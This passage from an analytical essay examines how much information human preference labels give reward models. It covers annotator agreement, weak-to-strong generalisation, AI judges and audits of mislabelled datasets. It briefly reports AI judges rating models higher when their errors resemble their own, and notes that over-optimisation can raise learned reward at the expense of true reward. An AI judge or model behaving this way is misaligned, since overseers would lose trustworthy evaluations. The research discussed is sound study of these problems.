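σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The highest of n normally distributed rewards is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

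If 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.26σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 3.90σ, an improvement of only 20%. If the optimisation budget K is 3 nats, the limit is 2.45σ in both cases, so the extra labels can't raise it. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 5.3 nats, and with 100,000 it stops at about 7.6. Optimising beyond that point may increase the learned score at the expense of true reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons.

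They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Its scores defined the true reward, so the experiment leaves out human error and isolates what is lost between labels and model. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

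The highest true reward rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of training labels. This formula explained 97–99% of the variation between reward models trained on different numbers of noiseless labels, and about 95–96% when a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The abstract reports only the 97–99% range. A straight line in M explained at most 57%. For the smallest reward models, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the experiment is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns from adding labels than of the exact formula.

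It also doesn't confirm the theory's explanation. In the theoretical model, labels provide no information about answers that nobody has compared. None of the test answers had been compared, so the theory taken literally would predict no gain. The gain came from generalising to new prompts and answers, which the model represents only loosely through p. Aouad and colleagues also chose the N that gave the highest true reward on the test prompts. Developers can't observe true reward, so they would probably do worse.

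### How well do reward models predict people's choices?

Testing a reward model on held-out human choices measures more directly how much it has learned from people. If the model matches a fraction a of these choices, its pick carries 1 − h(a) bits about the person's choice, where h is the binary entropy function. This assumes that the two answers are equally popular and that errors are equally likely in both directions.

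Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate research ideas that language models generated from the scientists' own papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people, converted each person's ratings into pairwise preferences, and trained reward models on them. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models, a public one and its developers' proprietary one, on votes between chatbot answers, excluding ties.

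| Held-out choices | Reward model | Match | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, which idea is more novel | Trained on scientists' ratings | 69% | 0.11 |
| Biologists, which idea is more feasible | Trained on scientists' ratings | 62% | 0.04 |
| Scientists, which idea is more novel | Leading general reward model | 49% | 0.00 |
| Chatbot votes, coding | Public | 57% | 0.02 |
| Chatbot votes, coding | Proprietary | 74% | 0.17 |
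| Chatbot votes, mathematics | Proprietary | 88% | 0.46 |

The general model in the third row was the best of three that Bao and colleagues took from the top of the RewardBench rankings. It did little better on feasibility (53%) or on whether an idea was likely to be true (55%). A high rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a different group's preferences. The chatbot figures come from small samples, with only 120 pairs for mathematics.

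When a model matches fewer than 100% of human labels, the shortfall doesn't show how much it failed to learn, because people's choices are noisy. If 18.5% of the labels are wrong, even a model that always picked the better answer would match only 81.5% of them. A model that matches 70% picks the better answer about 82% of the time if its errors are independent of the annotators'. If it has learned their errors, its accuracy could be much lower.

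The rate at which people agree with each other doesn't limit how often a model can match their choices either. Bao and colleagues compare their results with the agreement rate among conference reviewers, who agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The reviewers' task was different, but the figure is useful as an example. If each person independently sides with the majority at the same rate on every pair, 61% agreement implies that this rate is 73%. A model that always predicted the majority view would then match 73% of individual choices. A reward model that matches people more often than they match each other may therefore still have missed much of what their labels contain.

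In IsoVRBench, one video in each pair comes from a weakened process, such as fewer generation steps or a smaller generator, so the better video is known without asking people to vote. People chose correctly in 84–100% of cases, depending on the type of change, and beat the best of nine reward models on every type. For videos made with fewer steps, the gap was small (84% against 80.5%) and could be due to chance, since people judged only 45 pairs of each type. For most other types, the gap was larger than sampling error, so people detected those differences more reliably than any of the nine models.

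## Can a model know more about the target than its labels tell it?

A model can be right more often than the labels it learned from. It can do this by averaging out independent mistakes across many labels, which the data processing inequality allows, or by using information about the target that never passed through the labels. In the second case, the chain from value to judgement to label to model no longer limits the model's information about the target.

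### Averaging across similar items

Suppose the correct label for each of nine pairs in a dataset depends on whether cold-and-flu sachets count towards the daily limit for paracetamol. Each label is wrong 18.5% of the time, independently of the others. If a model applies one rule to all nine pairs and chooses the rule that most labels support, it chooses the wrong rule only 1.4% of the time. Otherwise it gets all nine pairs right, including those with wrong labels.

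The inequality applies to the whole list of labels, as it does with several votes on one pair. Together, the nine labels carry 0.94 bits about the correct rule, and the model's choice of rule carries 0.89 bits.

Averaging works only if the model treats the nine pairs as the same question. A model that memorised a separate verdict for each pair would repeat every mistake in the labels. The labels alone don't show that the pairs belong together. This has to come from the model's design or from earlier training, so averaging often depends on a second source of information too.

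### What a second source adds

Let A now stand for a source of information other than the labels. The chain rule for mutual information gives what the labels and the source hold together:

I(V;L,A) = I(V;L) + I(V;A|L).

The last term is the information the source adds about the target once the labels are known. It is never negative, and it is zero if the source and the target are independent given the labels. The table applies the rule to one label with an 18.5% error rate.

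| Added source | Bits about V on its own | Bits it adds to the label |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the label | 0.31 | 0 |
| A checker with independent errors, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| A log of which labels are wrong | 0 | 0.69 |

The checker adds less information when the labels are already available than it provides alone, because it often only confirms the label. The log alone contains no information about which answer is better, but anyone who has both the log and the labels can reverse the wrong labels.

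With a second source, A, the data processing inequality becomes I(V;θ) ≤ I(V;L,A). Rodriguez Dominguez uses the chain rule to argue that added sources lower the error floor. Strictly, they lower the limit on how small the error can be, and the model benefits only if training makes use of them. The paper's experiment with school maths problems can't test how useful a realistic source would be, because its added source was an answer checker.

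### Pretraining, tests, retrieval and experts

A model pretrained on medicine leaflets may have learned that many sachets contain paracetamol. The people who wrote the leaflets had no reason to make the same mistakes as annotators skimming a chatbot's answers, so the text can add a lot of information about pairs that the annotators get wrong. It adds less when the annotators' mistake is a popular belief, because that belief will also be common in the training text.

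Pretraining can also reduce how much information the labels have to convey. If a model already distinguishes 1,024 qualities that a developer might want, such as accuracy or brevity, the labels only have to identify which one the developer wants, which takes 10 bits if all are equally likely.

Program tests help if they catch errors that people miss. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that about 69% of the programs evaluators approve are correct. Now add a test that passes every correct program and fails half the wrong ones, whether or not evaluators approved them. Just over 80% of the programs that pass both checks are correct. If the test fails only programs that the evaluators had already rejected, the figure stays at about 69%.

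Retrieval means looking up documents as needed, such as the leaflet for a particular sachet. If an annotator reads the leaflet before judging, its information reaches the model through the label. A model that retrieves the leaflet while answering can be right even when neither the labels nor its parameters contain the information. Rodriguez Dominguez lists retrieval among the sources that can remove the floor, but the paper's experiments don't test it.

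Experts add the most information where annotators agree on the wrong answer. If the annotators' votes are wrong on 10% of pairs no matter how many people vote, an infallible expert adds 0.47 bits for each pair checked. Checking every pair would be expensive, but a few checks might reveal a common cause of the errors, such as a preference for warm answers, which the developer could correct for throughout the dataset.

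### AI feedback as a further stage

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method still begins with RLHF, so it doesn't replace human labels entirely.

Writing the principles loses information about the target value. "Choose the more helpful and honest answer" doesn't settle which answer to choose when one is more helpful and the other more honest. Two developers who would decide that case differently could write the same sentence, and no AI judge could infer from it which answer its developer would prefer. The judge can lose more information by misapplying the principles.

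Pretraining adds information at the same stage. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other has better style, and the developers are equally likely to want either quality. Someone who knows only the principle "prefer accuracy", or only which answer is more accurate, has 0 bits of information about which answer is better. Knowing both gives the full bit. A short list of principles can therefore settle a huge number of pairs, but only because the judge's pretraining supplies the facts about each pair.

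An AI judge can add new information about the target if its pretraining covered facts that the annotators didn't know. Rodriguez Dominguez holds that AI-generated signals can reduce random error but don't add fundamentally new information about the target, which is right for a judge that learned everything it knows from the same human labels.

How much such a judge adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If the votes are again wrong on 10% of pairs, an AI judge that is also wrong on 10% of pairs adds 0.21 bits when its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. If it is wrong on the same pairs, it adds nothing, even though its accuracy is the same. A judge trained to predict human preferences will probably be closer to the second case.

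AI judges can also share mistakes with the models they judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held for every judge after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

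Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues measured a high error correlation among frontier judges in 2026, which is consistent with that finding. Combining better judges may therefore help less than their individual accuracy suggests.

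### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best score it could reach.

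Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, writes as

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including the errors, recovers none of it.

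Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Students recovered much less of the gap in reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, usually about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

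They also warned that their setup might be too easy, because the pretraining text already contained examples of people doing such tasks well. The students could draw on those examples, which might not exist for tasks beyond human ability. Human errors may also be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students, because the future model will have trained on so much human writing.

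Later experiments support the idea that the gain comes largely from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, from different points in pretraining. They trained each version on a weaker model's labels for two preference datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The earliest versions did poorly. Later ones outperformed the weaker model, and then progress levelled off. Only the pretraining differed between versions of each model, so this is better evidence for a side channel than a comparison of different models would be. But the test labels also recorded human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining corrects mistakes that most people make.

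Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear classifier could predict the correct label from the model's internal features. This is less informative than it sounds, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on fixed features.

The chain rule suggests that a student should gain most when its own errors differ from its supervisor's. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes were less similar to their supervisors' (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). On average, supervisors scored 79.2%, students 82.5% and models trained on correct labels 86.3%, so students closed 46% of the gap between the other two.

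When the supervisor got a question wrong and the model trained on correct labels got it right, students were right 71.9% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the students' own knowledge. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Chance may explain part of both results, because two training runs of the same model can disagree on hard questions.

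### When students copy their supervisors' errors

One model's labels behave like those of an annotator with fixed opinions, and Burns and colleagues expected a student trained on unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly. Their students did move towards imitation. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for reward modelling and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

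Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits in a simple case, where the student's prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features and it has unlimited examples. The student copies any part of the supervisor's error that it can express with those features, and drops the rest. For example, if warmth is one of the features, the student fully inherits a supervisor's liking for warm answers. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6, so the most accurate supervisor may not produce the most accurate student.

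This result seems to conflict with another finding by Burns and colleagues, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Larger students can represent more functions, so with unlimited data they should copy more errors. The likely explanation is that the students in the experiments had limited data and first learned what pretraining had made easy, which was more often the task itself than a small model's particular mistakes.

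Errors that are easy to learn are more dangerous. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that a student can fail to outperform its supervisor when the supervisor or the unlabelled data contain misleading patterns. For example, if warm answers are usually accurate in training, a student may learn to reward warmth.

A student can also outperform its supervisor without any side channel. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear regression with a student of the same design as its teacher. The student improves on the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is within a certain range, which depends on the data. With too few examples, the student gets too little signal, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. In some cases the range covers every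 number of examples up to the number of parameters, and in others it splits into two.

The student in this proof has no more information than its teacher, consistent with the data processing inequality. It makes fewer errors because it discards more noise than signal. Suppose a teacher estimates quantities that have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and its errors are independent with a variance of 1. Halving every estimate cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5, even though the halved estimates contain the same information, since doubling them recovers the originals.

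Given this proof, Yao and colleagues' claim that pretraining is essential for beating a supervisor is too strong in general, and they acknowledge that such gains can occur without it in special settings. The claim is more plausible for language models. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that in language models, too, the student eventually lost its advantage as teacher-labelled examples were added.

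Several papers therefore treat some disagreement with the supervisor as useful. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses bounds of the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and the remainder 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.14. A student that matches every label has no misfit, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. The remainder vanishes in an ideal case where the student's prediction equals the average over the teachers that could have produced that student, which is a form of averaging. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against training the student for too long.

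Choosing where to disagree is harder, because it requires knowing where the supervisor is wrong. Li and Cai describe two situations in which each supervisor makes the same predictions in both, even on unlimited unlabelled data. A model trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Comparing the supervisors can't show which situation applies, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share.

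A few correct labels from experts can be enough to choose the best weights for m supervisors. This choice involves at most m − 1 unknown quantities, so the number of expert labels needed doesn't have to grow with the number of features the student uses. The result applies to linear students, and fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't meet its conditions.

*Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network to predict, from the supervisor's internal state, whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct, and keeps only the labels predicted to be correct. The paper reports that students trained on these labels matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct ones. The network's predictions are an imperfect version of the log of wrong labels in the earlier table. The network has to learn from examples whose correct labels are known, so this method too relies on information from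 outside the weak labels.

Other training data can also make weak feedback more useful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason using few examples, noisy rewards, or substitute rewards that needed no correct answers. A small Llama model did not generalise in any of these settings at first, but it did in all three after further pretraining on relevant text and training on worked reasoning. The training on worked reasoning was necessary, and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect.

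### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, which may be far more than any real model could. Xu, Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set F of prediction rules that the learner is able to use. Each rule takes some data X and gives a probability for each possible value of V. Let H_F(V|X) be the lowest average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value that any rule in F can achieve. Let H_F(V) be the same quantity for rules that don't see X. The usable information is

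I_F(X→V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|X).

If F contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted text. Suppose a pharmacist writes down which of two answers is accurate and encrypts the note with RSA, a standard method whose public key anyone can see. With unlimited computing power, an observer could work out the private key and read the note, so the encrypted note carries the full 1 bit of information. An ordinary text classifier could do no better than guess, so the information it can use is about 0 bits. Processing the note by decrypting it raises the usable information to 1 bit. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information.

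*Data Checklist* (2024) replies that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A short calculation supports this. If F includes the rule that always predicts the true base rates, then H_F(V) = H(V). No rule can do better on average than H(V|X), so usable information can't exceed mutual information. For any processing step t, therefore,

I_F(t(X)→V) ≤ I(t(X);V) ≤ I(X;V).

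Better processing can bring a learner closer to the 0.31 bits in a label, but not beyond them.

A second reply is that the processing step contains information. Pimentel and Cotterell, in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), also argue that the inequality fits machine learning poorly. The blogger lydianottingham, who disclaims any training in the field, examines their example, in which subtracting the true mean of a distribution makes data more useful. That subtraction requires already knowing the mean. Similarly, a language model's features are useful because the model learned from a great deal of text, and an account that leaves out the text makes the information seem to come from nowhere.

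This reply works for the unknown mean and for pretrained features. It works less well for RSA, although lydianottingham applies it there, arguing that an observer must know the language to recognise the right decryption. With basic RSA and a known public key, a ciphertext has only one possible decryption, and finding it takes computation but no other facts about the message. Computation alone can therefore increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information.

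Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the objection using AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules, without examples of human play. The rules and the training procedure are short, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information, yet it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They caution that it doesn't indicate whether that structure is useful for a particular task, so a high value wouldn't show that a model had learned what its developers wanted.

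How much the objection matters depends on the target. The answer to a school maths problem follows from the problem itself, so once the prompt is given, V has no entropy and a label carries 0 bits about it. The inequality then doesn't usefully limit a model that can work out the answer, and a model with enough computing power could outperform every annotator. But the prompt doesn't determine whether a brand of sachet contains paracetamol, or how much the developers value accuracy over tone. If the labels and every other source also leave such a fact undetermined, a model can't recover it through more computation.

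## Where in the chain has the loss been measured?

To measure what one stage loses, researchers have to observe both its input and its output. For the judging stage, these are the target value and the evaluator's judgement of it. Researchers know the target value when they plant errors or use questions with an answer key. Where no key exists, they can use expert review instead, although experts make mistakes too.

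A test of evaluators needs correct items as well as faulty ones, because an evaluator who rejects everything catches every fault. If half the ratings in the teaching-video test had been wrong, an expert who caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings would have provided 0.11 bits of information about whether a rating was correct. The coding experiment gives only a miss rate, which can't be converted into bits on its own.

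To measure loss at the recording step, researchers need to compare what the annotator thought with the label that was stored. They could ask annotators to explain in their own words which answer is better before showing them the form, and then check the stored labels against those explanations. Audits, in which new reviewers examine stored labels, are a cheaper substitute. But reviewers rarely know what the original annotator thought, so when they reject a label, they usually can't tell whether the annotator judged badly or the judgement was recorded wrongly. Most audits therefore measure the loss from judging and recording together.

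For training, the comparison is between a model's predictions and labels held back from it.

Agreement between annotators compares two labels that have each been through both judging and recording, so it can't isolate the loss at either stage. It also uses no information about the target, so an error that every annotator makes raises the agreement rate as much as a correct answer would.

### Converting agreement into bits

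Suppose two judges answer a two-way question whose answers are equally common. Each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

r = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2,

and each judge's label carries 1 − h(a) bits. Agreement of 73% implies an accuracy of 83.9% and 0.36 bits. Agreement of 63% implies 75.5% and 0.20 bits. (The equation has a second solution, 1 − a, because two judges who are usually wrong also agree with each other. Agreement can't rule that out.)

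The result can be too high or too low, depending on which assumption fails. The table shows the formula's result in four cases where the right figure is known.

| Assumption that fails | Case | Formula's estimate | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | Annotators share errors on 10% of pairs, as in the earlier example | 0.51 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Judges are equally accurate | One errs 5% of the time, the other 32% | 0.25 bits | 0.40 bits on average |
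| Items are equally hard | Both are always right on 70% of pairs and guess on the rest | 0.59 bits | 0.39 bits, or 0.70 if a reader can tell which pairs are hard |
| Answers are equally common | One judge accepts all 200 items, the other 199 | 0.97 bits | 0 bits for the first judge |

The estimate is too high when the judges share errors, which is the most worrying failure because shared errors cannot be detected from the labels. If the judges differ in skill, the estimate is too low, because the formula gives roughly their typical accuracy and does not account for how much the better judge contributes.

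The last row is a real case from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched, and they agreed on 99.5%. Their Cohen's kappa was zero, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was zero because the first annotator gave the same answer every time, so those answers carried no information about which pairs were properly matched. Preference data avoids this problem if the developer shuffles the order of the responses being compared, because each position is then equally likely to hold the better one.

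Agreement between judges limits their accuracy even without these assumptions. If a two-way question has a right answer and two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least (1 − r)/2, where r is the rate at which they agree, so judges who agree 73% of the time can't average more than 86.5% accuracy. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since judges who always agree may always be wrong. The limit doesn't apply to questions of taste, where two people can disagree while both report their own preferences correctly.

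### How often do people agree with others and with themselves?

Repeating a comparison with the same person shows how much that person's judgement varies, separately from differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to notes about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

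With 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The test also counted a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, which makes people look a little less consistent than they were.

Agreement between different people varies by dataset. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants compare answers from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, and their choices matched the stored labels 56.1% of the time. Wu also cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the original annotators. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports agreement near 80% between its annotators on 300 prompts, above the 60–75% it cites for comparison.

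The table shows these rates converted with the formula. For the repeat test, "accuracy" means how often a choice matches the person's own lasting preference, if they have one.

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person after three days | 68.0% | 80.0% | 0.28 |
| Same person, first preference strong | 73.9% | 84.6% | 0.38 |
| Same person, first preference slight | 58.6% | 70.8% | 0.13 |
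| Wu's participants and stored HH labels | 56.1% | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| Anthropic's researchers and HH annotators | 63% | 75.5% | 0.20 |
| Annotators in *TaP* | about 80% | 88.7% | 0.49 |

The rows cover different questions and different people, so their order is only weak evidence of which group was more careful. *TaP* also let annotators choose a tie, which the formula doesn't account for.

Some studies report correlations instead, which can make agreement look much higher. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated AI answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. But a correlation depends on how much the items differ. If a set contains both excellent and very bad answers, people will rank them similarly even if they would disagree about which of two good answers is better, and preference datasets contain many pairs of good answers.

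Averages over a group are also steadier than individual labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how much people like advertisements placed in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves. The overall preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of 0.966 or higher. The paper cautions that this isn't a ceiling on human performance. It doesn't measure accuracy either, because any bias the annotators share appears in both halves.

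Repeat tests have the same limitation. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and a language model each scored how much cited work contributed to 50 papers, and did so twice. The model's two sets of scores agreed more closely than the people's did. The paper warns that this doesn't make the model more accurate, since a model can reproduce the same bias every time.

Comparing annotators' agreement with one another to their consistency with themselves can still help explain disagreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were. Their agreement with one another was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (also 0 at chance and 1 when perfect) of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Yet they mostly gave a pair the same rating when they saw it again after a long delay, with the order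 reversed. Careless clicking would have lowered both kinds of consistency, so the pattern fits annotators who apply different standards but each apply their own consistently. These were ratings of similarity, though, and preferences may be less stable.

### What audits of stored labels found

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the HH dataset's labels against eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Each model scored both answers in a pair, and the researchers counted how many models preferred the answer labelled as chosen.

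| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that over a quarter of the dataset is unreliable. Some labels do look wrong. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed, while the rejected answer suggested a bed and toys. All eight models preferred the rejected answer.

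But the models can't settle which labels are correct, because they can share errors and have to prefer one answer even when both are bad. To find out why labels and models disagreed, three people relabelled 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table, and explained their choices. The researchers then traced the problems to six sources: plain mislabelling, questions of taste, different criteria, different thresholds, two harmful answers, and two false or irrelevant answers.

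Mislabelling was common only among pairs whose label no model supported. Of those pairs where the three reviewers also rejected the label, 64% were mislabelled. Pairs without any model's support make up 7.1% of the dataset, so the clear mislabels among them amount to less than 5% of all pairs. Mislabelling was rare among pairs on which the reviewers disagreed with one another. Much of the disputed quarter probably consists of close calls, matters of taste and pairs of bad answers, which have no correct label to restore.

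A quarter of the 160 relabelled pairs came from a group that makes up 7% of the data, so raw percentages from this sample overstate how common bad labels are. A later paper from the same laboratory reports that reviewers preferred the rejected answer in 25% of 160 pairs. If these are the same pairs, the rate for the whole dataset is probably below 25%.

Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate that about 25% of pairs in the HH data are mislabelled, without using any new labels. They add a scaling factor, ξ, to the model's predictions in their version of DPO, which discounts improbable labels. If the correct model gives flipped labels almost no probability, it can account only for the unflipped part of the data, so ξ settles near the unflipped share and 1 − ξ estimates the flipped share. The labels with the lowest probability are treated as suspected flips.

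They tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves. On film reviews, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default setting gave an estimate of 24%, and other settings gave estimates from 25% to 44%. On a curated version of the HH data, the estimates were nearly perfect.

On the original HH data, the estimate could therefore be too low, if it has levelled off as it did with the film reviews. It could also be too high, because the tests used random flips and Fujisawa and colleagues had removed film-review pairs with nearly equal scores. Real annotators often split 60–40. The minority's labels are then neither mistakes nor very unlikely, so the assumption behind the estimate fails. When the researchers read the suspect pairs, they often found harmful requests where both answers gave information, the same "both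 bad" problem that Yeh and colleagues found.

In both papers, GPT-4 judged models trained on the cleaned data to be better. In the older audit's best result, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original labels. This is good evidence that cleaning makes the labels more consistent with what other AI systems prefer, but weaker evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because GPT-4 may prefer the same responses as the reward models.

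The 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and annotators also implies an error rate of about 25%, so three methods give nearly the same number. I don't think this should reassure developers.

All three count close calls and matters of taste as errors. The figure from the reward models also depends on the cut-off, and is 7% if only the labels that no model supported are counted. Checking whether the two audits flag the same pairs would be a better test. If a quarter of the labels were random flips, each label would carry at most 0.19 bits about which answer is better.

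### Errors in recording alone

Recording errors are easiest to isolate when the original entries survive and someone can reprocess them. Wu describes such a case in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings by an AI system. A bug had corrupted the scores, and correcting them changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after the dataset's release. The loss came entirely from recording, since no annotator's judgement was involved.

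Wu's main experiment suggests that asking annotators to confirm their entries would rarely catch such errors. Participants chose the better of two answers, then explained their choice on a new page that displayed the chosen answer. Four times per participant, the page displayed the rejected answer instead. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page instead displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

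An ordinary database would have kept the first click, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong. It also doesn't show that participants had no preference, because they saw one answer without the other and had to recognise it from memory, and some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

### Separating training losses from noisy labels

A repeat test can also help to isolate what training loses. Suppose a person's label matches their lasting preference with probability s, and a model matches that preference with probability q. If their errors are independent, the model matches the label with probability m, where

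2m − 1 = (2q − 1)(2s − 1).

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 72.8% of strong preferences from people it hadn't trained on. The estimate of s from the repeat test is 84.6% for such preferences, which makes q about 83%. If so, the model was right and the label wrong in nearly half of the mismatches. The method is sound, but the repeat test has only 46 comparisons, too few for a reliable estimate of q. The repeat rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, in which case the formula gives an impossible q of just over 100%.

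Developers who track only a model's match rate can also miss most of the effect of label errors. Wu trained reward models on HH labels after swapping some at random. Swapping 10% lowered the match rate by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. This roughly fits the earlier arithmetic, in which random swaps shrink score gaps without reversing them and the gap for close pairs should halve at 25%.

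### Was there a stable preference to measure?

A person who gives different answers on different days may have a lasting preference but report it unreliably, or may have no lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the second explanation is often right, especially for questions about values. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

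They looked for such cases in two datasets where people score single items from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They counted one person's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of these pairs of ratings, 19.9% were inconsistent in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

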